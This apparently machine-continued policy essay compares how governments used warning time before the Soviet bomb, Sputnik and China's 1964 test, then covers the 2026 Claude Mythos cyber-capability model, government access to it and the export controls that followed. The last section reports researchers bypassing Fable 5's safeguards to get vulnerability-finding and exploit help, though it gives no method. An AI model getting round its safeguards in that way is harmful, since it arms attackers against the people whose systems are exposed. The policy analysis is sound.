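Moscow had said publicly that it would launch a satellite, so the Eisenhower administration had no secret to protect by keeping quiet about Sputnik. It could have told Americans months ahead that the Soviets might be first and why this mattered less than it seemed. According to Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, the administration prepared neither the public nor opinion leaders, and it did not expect Americans to see coming second as a sign of danger. In a University of Michigan survey a few months before the launch, more than half of American adults had heard nothing about satellites.

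One reason to stay silent was that a warning would have led Congress to ask why the Army's rocket was not flying, and Eisenhower had already decided not to race.

After Sputnik's launch on 4 October, officials belittled it. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the chief of naval research, called it a hunk of iron that almost anybody could launch. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Sherman Adams, spoke of an "outer space basketball game". At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He may have been right about the military danger, but part of his confidence came from spy-plane photographs that he had to keep secret. Lehman writes that many people took the officials' remarks as sour grapes, and that belittling the Soviet achievement after first welcoming it made the United States look outclassed. When officials added that American nuclear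 weapons already outweighed any new threat, they only led people to question their competence.

The White House also announced on 9 October that the Vanguard project would launch its first small test satellite in December. This turned a trial of an unproven rocket into the American reply to Sputnik. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December the Vanguard rocket blew up on its launch pad. Lehman says the press had been describing the United States as moving to regain the lead, but now described it as falling further behind.

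Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958, but it weighed only 31 pounds and did little to change the mood. A Soviet launch failed three days later, but the Soviet government did not announce it. A second Vanguard failed publicly two days after that.

### How wide was the alarm?

Polls suggest that ordinary Americans worried less than the headlines implied. When Gallup asked people in Washington and Chicago that October whether Sputnik was a serious blow to American prestige, they split about evenly. Donald Michael, a social psychologist who reviewed the surveys in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960, concluded that most of the public was less startled than journalists and politicians had claimed.

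Politicians and the press enlarged the crisis. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called for an investigation, and newspapers moved from reporting one satellite to warning of a "missile gap", which became an issue in the 1960 election. But they did not invent the worry, because a sensible reader could work out alone that a rocket able to lift half a ton into orbit could also carry a warhead a long way. People who followed defence probably became alarmed at Sputnik and saw reasons to stay alarmed in Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion.

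Lehman blames the mishandled response for much more, including some of the Soviet boldness that led to the Berlin and Cuban crises. That is hard to establish. He mentions that a recession and an influenza pandemic were also making Americans gloomy, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to test a new president in 1961.

### Announcing China's test before it happened

American officials had worried for years about how Asia would react to a Chinese bomb. An early State Department paper warned that a test would add to a feeling that "communism is the wave of the future" (described in Unredacted, 2010). In 1962, officials feared that neighbouring governments would rush to make terms with Beijing. That September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved a campaign to soften the shock of a test (Burr and Richelson, 2001). In the secret part of the campaign, the CIA would prepare material for foreign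 newspapers to print without naming the source.

In the summer of 1964, satellite photographs showed that China had prepared a test site at Lop Nur, in the west of the country. The intelligence agencies reviewed their forecast on 26 August. They admitted it would be odd to prepare a site with no device to test there, but they could not see where China would have got enough plutonium. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, quotes their conclusion that "on balance" a test would come only after the end of 1964. In September the Soviet ambassador said a test could come at almost any time, but the CIA's analysts did not change their minds.

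China tested a nuclear device on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The device used uranium from a plant that the analysts thought had not been running long enough to supply it. As with the Soviet bomb, they had relied too heavily on what they knew of the rival's supplies.

Before the analysts had agreed, the State Department's planning chief, Walt Rostow (1964), sent Rusk a plan on 26 September titled *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test*. A senior figure would say publicly that the government was anticipating a test. Officials would then remind reporters that 1 October, the anniversary of Communist rule, was a possible date, without predicting a test that day. Embassies would ask other governments how they intended to react. Officials would also recheck the statement for the day of the test, which they had agreed in substance a year earlier.

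Rostow also wanted every agency to use the same script, because he thought that one of the greatest dangers "arises within our own government". A Pentagon office wanted embassies to describe China's future stockpile as an "ever-increasing threat" to all nations. In October the same office wrote that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. The State Department was telling Asian governments that the test would change little, and they would have heard both messages. (Governments had a similar problem with the cryptography warnings of December 2026.)

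On 29 September Rusk announced that China might explode a device "in the near future". He said that the United States would know if it happened and would tell the public, and that American defence plans already allowed for it. He added that having a first device did not mean having a stockpile, according to Realtime1960s' *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964). CBS had just reported that a test was coming, so Rusk's announcement was partly a response to a leak.

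Rusk did not mention satellites in his statement. Four days later Drew Pearson (1964) told radio listeners that spy satellites and U-2 planes had photographed the preparations. The Press (*Groundless*, 1964) reported that Chinese sources had meanwhile called Rusk's statement groundless and asked why he had made it at that moment. China still tested two weeks later, so neither the warning nor the leak seems to have changed its plans.

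### Did Rusk's warning work?

On 16 October, President Johnson said the test was "no surprise to the United States Government" and cited Rusk's warning as proof (Johnson, 1964, *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*). Three days later, Rusk told congressional leaders that several ambassadors had found the warning very useful in limiting the test's impact, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). A State Department official reported "no panic" in East Asia except in Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek told a visiting CIA official that American explanations left him "unconsoled". Chiang feared that China would destroy Taiwan before anyone could help, and American explanations were unlikely to remove that fear, however they were worded.

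This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because ambassadors tend to be polite to secretaries of state. More importantly, State Department analysts had predicted in May 1963 that a test would shock Taiwan and that Japan would be uneasy but not completely surprised. Events turned out much as they expected, so the warning may have added little to what Asian governments already thought. Issuing the warning also took very little effort, so even a small benefit would have justified it.

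Rusk was disappointed that the world did not condemn China more strongly. But his department had spent two years telling people that the test would not matter much, so he had little reason to expect outrage.

### The choices in each case

| | 1949 | 1957 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in hand | 20 days from the first alarm to the announcement | 206 days from the March estimate to the launch | 51 days from the August estimate to the test |
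| Who spoke first | Truman, 25 days after the test | Moscow | Rusk, 17 days before the test |
| Evidence officials showed | None | None | None |
| Action announced with the news | Renewed call for international control | A launch in December, which failed | A promise to confirm any test |

Whether to speak before an uncertain event depends on what a false warning would cost. Let p be the chance that the event comes soon, B the harm that a warning prevents if it does, and C the harm that the warning causes if it does not. Warning is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

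p > C / (B + C)

If a false warning does a quarter as much harm as a true one prevents, a 20% chance that the warning is true is enough to justify giving it. Rusk could therefore accept the August estimate that a test in 1964 was less likely than not, and still be right to speak. He limited the harm a false warning would do by giving no date. Repeated false warnings would increase that harm, as the Dutch found in 1940. A government announcing an unpatched software flaw must also consider that the announcement tells attackers where to look.

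In 1949 and 1964, the public accepted the government's claim without evidence because few people had a reason to doubt it. In 1964, it also helped that the test itself would soon settle the question. Withholding evidence did not work for Eisenhower in 1957, when he was asking people to believe that Sputnik, which they could see, was harmless. Officials who expect disbelief should identify in advance some evidence they can release, or ask outsiders with security clearances to vouch for them.

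The speaker's rank also tells people how serious the news is. Ross worried about this in 1949, though it is hard to imagine anyone below the president announcing the end of the American monopoly. In October 1951, Truman left the announcement of another Soviet test to his press secretary, Short (1951), who called it a bomb and again gave no details. Rostow first considered having a diplomat or a senator give the 1964 warning. Rusk was a reasonable compromise because he was senior enough for foreign governments to take notice, and the president could still speak on the day of the test.

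When a government announces the news, it should promise only what it can certainly do. Rusk promised only to confirm the test, and the detection system was already running. In 1957 the White House promised a launch by a rocket that had never put anything into orbit.

To judge an announcement, officials have to write down beforehand what they want it to prevent. In 1964 they wanted to keep Asian governments from making terms with Beijing, which they could check country by country. The embassies had asked about local attitudes in July, so they could have asked the same questions again in November and compared countries that had received many briefings with those that had received few. For a software warning, officials could measure how many people installed the fix. They should check more than once. In the week after Truman's 1949 statement they would have found the public calm, but four months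 later he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

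## Institutions created after a shock

In the months after a revelation, legislators often fund things they had refused to fund before, and agencies accept changes they had resisted. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Truman administration used those months to make a decision about a new weapon and write a strategy, but it asked for very little money until war broke out in Korea. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration and Congress founded several bodies within a year. The quickest results came from work that had begun well before the launch.

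### The hydrogen bomb decision

Part of the American response was already being drafted when the Soviet Union tested its bomb. *Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a joint plan by the military, the State Department and the AEC to expand the production of bomb material. The test gave them a strong new argument for it. On 26 September 1949 the AEC's division directors met to list what else they could do. Commissioner Gordon Dean had warned that Congress would expect specific proposals, although he thought the commission was already "in an unusual state of readiness". Many of the directors' ideas were to build planned plants faster. Lilienthal did not oppose the plants, but he objected to basing the expansion plan on military requirements taken on trust.

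The hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing hydrogen isotopes instead of splitting heavy atoms, was a much bigger step. The AEC asked its scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed it. They wrote that the bomb's power had no inherent limit and that using it would mean killing huge numbers of civilians. They also thought the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation.

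Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They argued that even without inspectors, existing methods would very probably detect a test that broke the pledge. This was reasonable, since the Air Force's filters had been shown to work five weeks earlier. The United States never made the offer.

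The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted research on the hydrogen bomb to start immediately, and Congress was impatient. Advice to Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* warned that the Joint Committee was about to act and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Truman asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. On 31 January 1950, 155 days after the Soviet test, he accepted their recommendation that the AEC determine whether the weapon was feasible. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public only that he had ordered the AEC to keep working on every type of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them.

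The order was therefore to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could be built. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that in August it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. The first American hydrogen bomb exploded on 1 November 1952, well within the advisers' five-year estimate.

The Soviet test almost certainly brought the decision forward. Without it, Teller would have kept pressing for the bomb but would have had a harder time getting the question to the president that winter.

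### NSC-68 and the Korean War

On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also ordered a review of national strategy. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, quotes his order, which tied the review to the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other main reason for the review was the Communist victory in China. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff shows that the review replaced a similar one the National Security Council had ordered on 5 January.

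Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as the State Department's planning chief, led the six-week study. His group relied on a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and concluded that the United States and its allies had to build up their strength before then. The members agreed informally that annual military spending should rise from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

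Nitze and his colleagues left their cost estimates out of NSC-68. He later explained that with such a number in it, "we never would have gotten the concurrences" (quoted in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, chapter *NSC-68*). Truman received the paper on 7 April, said he would not "buy a pig in a poke", and sent it back for cost estimates. The Budget Bureau objected more fundamentally that the paper relied too much on military force and neglected the poverty and inequality that helped Communists win support in poorer countries.

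The budget figures in the Joint Chiefs' history show how little had changed by June.

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 1950 | Defence request for the year starting in July | $13.1 billion |
| 26 April | Extra request for aircraft and anti-submarine work | $0.35 billion |
| 25 June | North Korea invades South Korea | n/a |
| 24 July | First wartime request | $10.5 billion |
| 4 August | Second wartime request | $1.2 billion |
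| 1 December | Third wartime request | $16.8 billion |
| 6 January 1951 | Total that Congress had approved for the year | $43.0 billion |

On 4 May 1950, Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word". In the 300 days between the first Soviet atomic test and North Korea's invasion of the South, the administration asked for an extra $350 million, less than 3% of its defence budget. Once the war began, it asked for $28.5 billion in a little over four months. Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the invasion.

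The Korean War got officials the money to rearm, but NSC-68 had given them a reason to keep rearming after the emergency, mainly against the Soviet Union. The Council adopted the paper's conclusions on 29 September, when the North Koreans were in retreat and many people thought the war was nearly won. A companion paper said that even peace in Korea should make little difference to the programme.

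NSC 68 did not include a programme. On 3 July 1950 the Joint Chiefs' goal for 1954 was 12 Army divisions and 69 Air Force wings, and by 1 September it was 18 divisions and 95 wings. If Nitze's group had worked out two or three programmes with their costs, Truman might still have refused them in April, but his staff would have had plans ready in July.

### Four responses to Sputnik

The best-known measures after Sputnik all date from the following eleven months. The sums are approximate.

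| Measure | Date | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's science adviser and Science Advisory Committee | November 1957 | Scientific advice direct to the president | No research programme of its own |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | Military research outside the separate services, at first mostly on space and missile defence | $520 million at the start |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Law in July 1958, opened in October | Civilian space programme | Inherited a budget of $100 million a year |
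| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | Student loans, fellowships, and teaching of science, mathematics and languages | $1 billion over four years |

Two of the four institutions were largely reorganisations. NASA took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, with its laboratories and about 8,000 staff. The science committee already existed in the Office of Defense Mobilization. Lehman records that Eisenhower moved it into the White House 18 days after the launch of Sputnik 2.

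James Killian, the new science adviser and president of MIT, had already led a study of surprise attack for Eisenhower. According to MIT, his 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings between September 1954 and February 1955 and had access to every national defence programme. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *February 13, 1955* quotes their advice to make the intercontinental missile "a nationally supported effort of highest priority". They also recommended shorter-range missiles.

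The National Security Council discussed these recommendations in August 1955, more than two years before Sputnik. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that the council gave the Pentagon until 1 December to report on plans for a 1,500-mile missile. At the same meeting, Eisenhower complained that every new need led someone to suggest a new department, which caused confusion and overlap. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, worried about the number of new projects, because "once they get started, we can't stop".

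Existing projects produced results fastest. About three months after Sputnik, the Pentagon decided to speed up Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. Engineers took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. Lehman writes that this put missile submarines on patrol in 1960, and that a new design would have taken until at least 1965.

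### The rocket in storage

Explorer 1 depended on a backup that the administration had not meant to keep. In September 1956 the Army launched a Jupiter-C, a modified Redstone rocket, with a dummy top stage, and it climbed at least 650 miles. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* says a live top stage could have put a satellite into orbit. But the Navy had the satellite project, and the Army had orders to stay out of it. Major General John Medaris, who commanded the Army's missile agency, put two of the rockets into storage in case the Navy failed, according to Mental Floss' *The Secret Cold War History of the Missile*.

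The incoming defense secretary, Neil McElroy, happened to be visiting Medaris's base on the evening of Sputnik's launch. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun offered McElroy a satellite within 60 days of approval, and Medaris changed this to 90. The next day, Medaris told von Braun to start preparing quietly, without waiting for permission. The administration gave permission five days after Sputnik 2, according to *Explorer I Launch Team Recalls America's First Satellite*. Explorer 1 reached orbit 84 days after the 8 November approval.

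Eisenhower got his satellite in under three months because a general had exceeded his orders. A government can fund a fallback openly rather than count on an officer to do that. Storing two finished rockets must have cost very little compared with developing a new one.

### The missile gap

On 7 November 1957, a panel of outside experts studying civil defence warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The press obtained its findings in December. Intelligence agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing them in large numbers, and the apparent Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap".

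The forecasts rested mainly on how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Analysts overestimated Soviet capability because they knew the country had the factories but had little evidence of what the factories were making. In 1949 they had underestimated it because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 and photographed test sites, but never found missiles deployed in large numbers. That did not settle the argument, because the planes had covered only part of the country. Lehman writes that the fear of Soviet missiles made more flights seem urgent. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and a summit with Khrushchev collapsed.

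Satellites began returning film that August and soon photographed far more territory than the planes had. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower, and the United States was ahead. The Soviets had deployed only a handful of missiles, partly because the rocket that launched Sputnik made a poor weapon and they were working on a better one.

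Killian's panel had seen the danger of this kind of mistake. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* quotes the panel's request for more "hard facts" to reduce the risk of grossly overestimating or underestimating the threat. Those facts came only after President Kennedy had asked Congress, in March 1961, to speed up Polaris and expand production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. In 1955 Eisenhower had wanted a few missiles as a threat, "but not 1000 or more". The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, not counting other types. Its nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967.

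The missile gap explains only part of this. The expansion of bomb production began in 1949, and Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after learning that the gap did not exist. By then the services, the manufacturers and many members of Congress wanted the missiles for other reasons, so the better information came too late to stop the programme.

### The Morris worm and the first CERT

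In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer far faster than he had intended. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) says that it halted a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours, and that no emergency team existed to deal with it. Congress had already passed a Computer Security Act, which took effect that January, so the commentary goes too far when it adds that cybersecurity effectively began as a government concern the next day. But the Act covered standards and training, and did not give system administrators anyone to contact in an emergency.

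Within weeks, DARPA (formerly ARPA) funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, the first CERT, now called CERT/CC. The team was small, and its job wasn't limited to worms, so it could take on other kinds of security problem as they appeared. Other countries set up similar teams.

CERT/CC also shows that even an experienced institution cannot help with a danger it learns about too late. It had nearly 30 years' experience when Spectre was discovered, but nobody told it about the vulnerability in time.

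### Does change need a shock?

The defence budget of 1950 is the best evidence that a shock can move a government to act. Truman knew that the Soviets had the bomb, and he had a strategy paper and the support of the Joint Chiefs, but he held spending down until North Korea attacked. Similarly, the Department of Homeland Security got the power to scan other agencies' networks only after Heartbleed.

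Some measures came before the shock. The Air Force's detection network began work before the Soviet test, and Killian's panel reported before Sputnik. The joint American and Canadian air defence command opened a month before Sputnik to watch for bombers, and later took on missiles as well. These measures may have been partly a response to Pearl Harbor, which the people behind them all remembered. Killian's report was even called "Meeting the Threat of a Surprise Attack". But if the memory of an earlier disaster is enough to prompt action, officials can act without waiting for another.

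These few cases suggest that a determined official can get a study, a small monitoring unit or a fallback without a new shock. Tripling a budget or giving one agency power over others is much harder. Officials who want changes of that size should have them drafted and costed in advance, because after a shock governments mostly choose from existing proposals. They should also have let critics examine the drafts, since a government can choose a bad proposal over a better one because the bad one is ready.

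### Do new bodies prepare for the last surprise?

Some institutions created after a shock clearly prepare for a repeat of it. Much of the early money after Heartbleed went to OpenSSL, the software that contained the bug, and the United States spent the years after Sputnik preparing for more Soviet missiles than existed. But the last shock can also be a fair guide to the next one. The Soviet Union did deploy large numbers of missiles later in the 1960s, and the warning radars that the United States had built after Sputnik were in place to detect an attack.

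ARPA is the strongest counterexample. It lost most of its space work to NASA within about two years and had to find other projects, including the computer networking research that led to the internet. When a worm hit that network thirty years after Sputnik, ARPA was therefore the obvious agency to fund a response team, CERT/CC. ARPA's founders did not foresee this work, but they had given the agency a broad task and the freedom to change projects. CERT/CC lasted for a similar reason. An institution with one kind of equipment, or a mandate that names one threat, has more trouble adapting.

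A body that is allowed to work on anything is hard to hold to account. This matters more for an office that is supposed to act within days than for a research agency.

### Does a new body add time?

The formula for usable lead time gives a way to check:

gain = usable lead time with the new body − usable lead time without it

In the earlier 30-day example, the office spent 5 days confirming the flaw, 3 passing it on and 7 deciding, which left 15. Suppose the government pays for a laboratory that confirms flaws in 2 days, but also creates a coordinating committee that adds 4 days to the decision. The delays now total 16 days, one more than before. If the government keeps the laboratory but, instead of creating the committee, lets one official order emergency maintenance within a day, the delays fall to 6 days, which leaves 24.

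The figures for a real body should come from simulating how it would have handled past events with the people and powers it actually has, including at least one event of a kind its founders did not have in mind. Measures adopted after an AI revelation, such as the American ones that followed Claude Mythos, can be tested the same way.

Some worthwhile measures will not help a state respond to the next surprise. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 could not have helped anyone respond to a surprise in 1959, because its students were still in school. Lehman credits it with training much of the country's national security talent over the next four decades, and it should be judged on that result. Problems arise when officials justify a slow investment as an emergency measure, or continue an emergency measure after the emergency turns out to be imaginary.

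A government can address the second problem by attaching a condition to the money at the start. When Kennedy made his request in March 1961, the satellites were already returning film. Congress could have paid for the first part of the expansion and held back the rest until the photographs covered the areas where analysts expected to find missiles.

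## Government access to frontier AI models: Claude Mythos

The US Air Force detected the first Soviet nuclear test with its own planes, but no American agency had a similar way to observe an AI company's unreleased models. US officials learned what Claude Mythos could do when Anthropic, which built it, told them. This kind of notice depends on an *access arrangement*, an agreement or rule under which whoever has a capability shows it to a government. In April 2026, the United States had only parts of such an arrangement in place.

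### A model held back from release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview. Over a few weeks, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days), mostly without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

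Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models. This was in effect an embargo on a tool for finding software flaws, but with no agreed end date.

Many of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not publish its evidence for them. Instead it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code computed from the text. The code does not reveal the flaws, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute it and confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. A government that has to announce a finding but keep its details secret could do the same.

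News of Claude Mythos had leaked in March, and on the day of the announcement a small group in a private online forum accessed it without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

### How capable was it?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive announcement, much as the Air Force's detection unit had a budget to defend in 1949. The best outside check came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It had early access to Mythos and had run the same kinds of cyber test on AI models since 2023, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it could compare Mythos with older models.

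*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos captured it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never captured the network.

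Mythos failed on a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version captured the first network in six of ten attempts and completed the second simulation in three of ten. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on the first network could be luck, but completing the second simulation was new. Officials relying on the April results would have had outdated information by mid-May.

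These networks were easier targets than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

Critics questioned how new the capability was. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but he agreed with the people panicking about its implications. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort knew there was a flaw to find, which makes the task much easier than searching an entire operating system. His result still suggests that attackers with cheaper models could already find some of the flaws Mythos found. The software developer Simon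 Willison accepted the case for restricting Mythos (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026).

AISI described Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and that description seems the fairest. Mythos therefore surprised governments mainly by its timing. Anyone following AISI's tests could have expected such a model, though perhaps not that spring.

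### Being told, testing and defending

Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and other senior officials before the 7 April announcement, but the dates of those briefings are not public. Some of these offices then acted much faster than others.

| Body | Told of the capability | Able to test it | What it could protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Before 7 April | About 10 June | Civilian federal networks |
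| CAISI, Commerce's office for testing AI models | Commerce knew before 7 April | Reportedly in April | Nothing directly |
| NSA | Unknown | By 19 April | Military and intelligence systems |
| Treasury | By 7 April | Still negotiating in April | Nothing directly, but it could warn banks |
| AISI (Britain) | Unknown | April | Nothing directly |

The Treasury acted fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting and told them to take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of them were already in Washington for another event, which made the meeting easier to arrange. The banks could install overdue patches without the model, but finding unknown flaws in their own software was harder without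 it. Of the banks that Bloomberg names, only JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive could not attend the meeting, was among Glasswing's launch partners.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department and Anthropic were in dispute because the company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

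CISA had no access at first, although power companies and banks look to it for advice. It had lost more than a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed its request for access. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency got the model about 10 June, 64 days after the announcement, but still had no clear guidance from the White House on what to do with it. By then Anthropic had just released a successor, with safeguards, to the general public. Anonymous sources later told CPO Magazine that a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government software and had found many flaws.

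How much the delay mattered depends on when rivals caught up. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported on 1 July that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. If the head start ended then, it lasted 85 days from the announcement, and CISA had Mythos for about 21 of them. The comparison is rough, because a model can match another on benchmarks and still be worse at real attacks.

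But lack of access explains only part of the delay. CISA already had the legal power to order agencies to patch faster, and a briefing would have been enough for it to do so. It issued its directive with the three-day deadline on 10 June, eight days after a presidential order required such directives.

### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, but the administration also claimed a say. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", although Anthropic had presented the decision to do so as its own. Three weeks after the launch, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, both because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing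 the government's own use.

On 23 April, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, instead offered a less capable security model to thousands of vetted defenders. As in any embargo, giving more organisations access would protect more systems but make leaks more likely. A short list was riskiest for small utilities and hospitals, because they were unlikely to be on it and often have few security staff.

Other governments had less influence. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Britain could do more because AISI already had staff, tests and a working relationship with the company. Germany decided on 8 June to set up its own AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

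### The order of 2 June

Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day in office, and his administration spent the following year dismantling most of what Biden had built, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos reopened the question of government oversight, and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that described three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, the investor David Sacks wanted fewer, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

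Bessent and Wiles largely got their way. An early draft of the executive order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a later draft allowed 90 days for a voluntary review, and the final order cut this to 30 days.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with three parts. A developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. It could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and it could work with the government to choose those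 partners. A separate section told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair.

The 30-day period ends when the model is first released to partners, which may be well before the public release. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so under the order the government could have had it as early as February or March. But the order provides access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which offices get it, so CISA could have been left out again.

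The order gives CAISI no named role either. It mentions only CAISI's parent agency, as one of several bodies to consult. The Commerce Department would not tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why CAISI was not named.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

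The order cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

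The government never published its evidence, so outsiders have only the account of a company with a lot to lose. But that account is specific, and other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check it. If the account is correct, attackers lost very little because of the shutdown.

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 under the controls, although they could still use Anthropic's older models. American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June, after two weeks without it. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 resumed the next day. Officials said they had reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time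 but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and to warn it quickly of serious bypasses.

The legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law that lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one this broadly. The power was also a poor fit for the problem, because a way around safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Ten days earlier, the president's order had specified that its framework did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

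More early access might not have prevented any of this. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Officials lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and therefore when to act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

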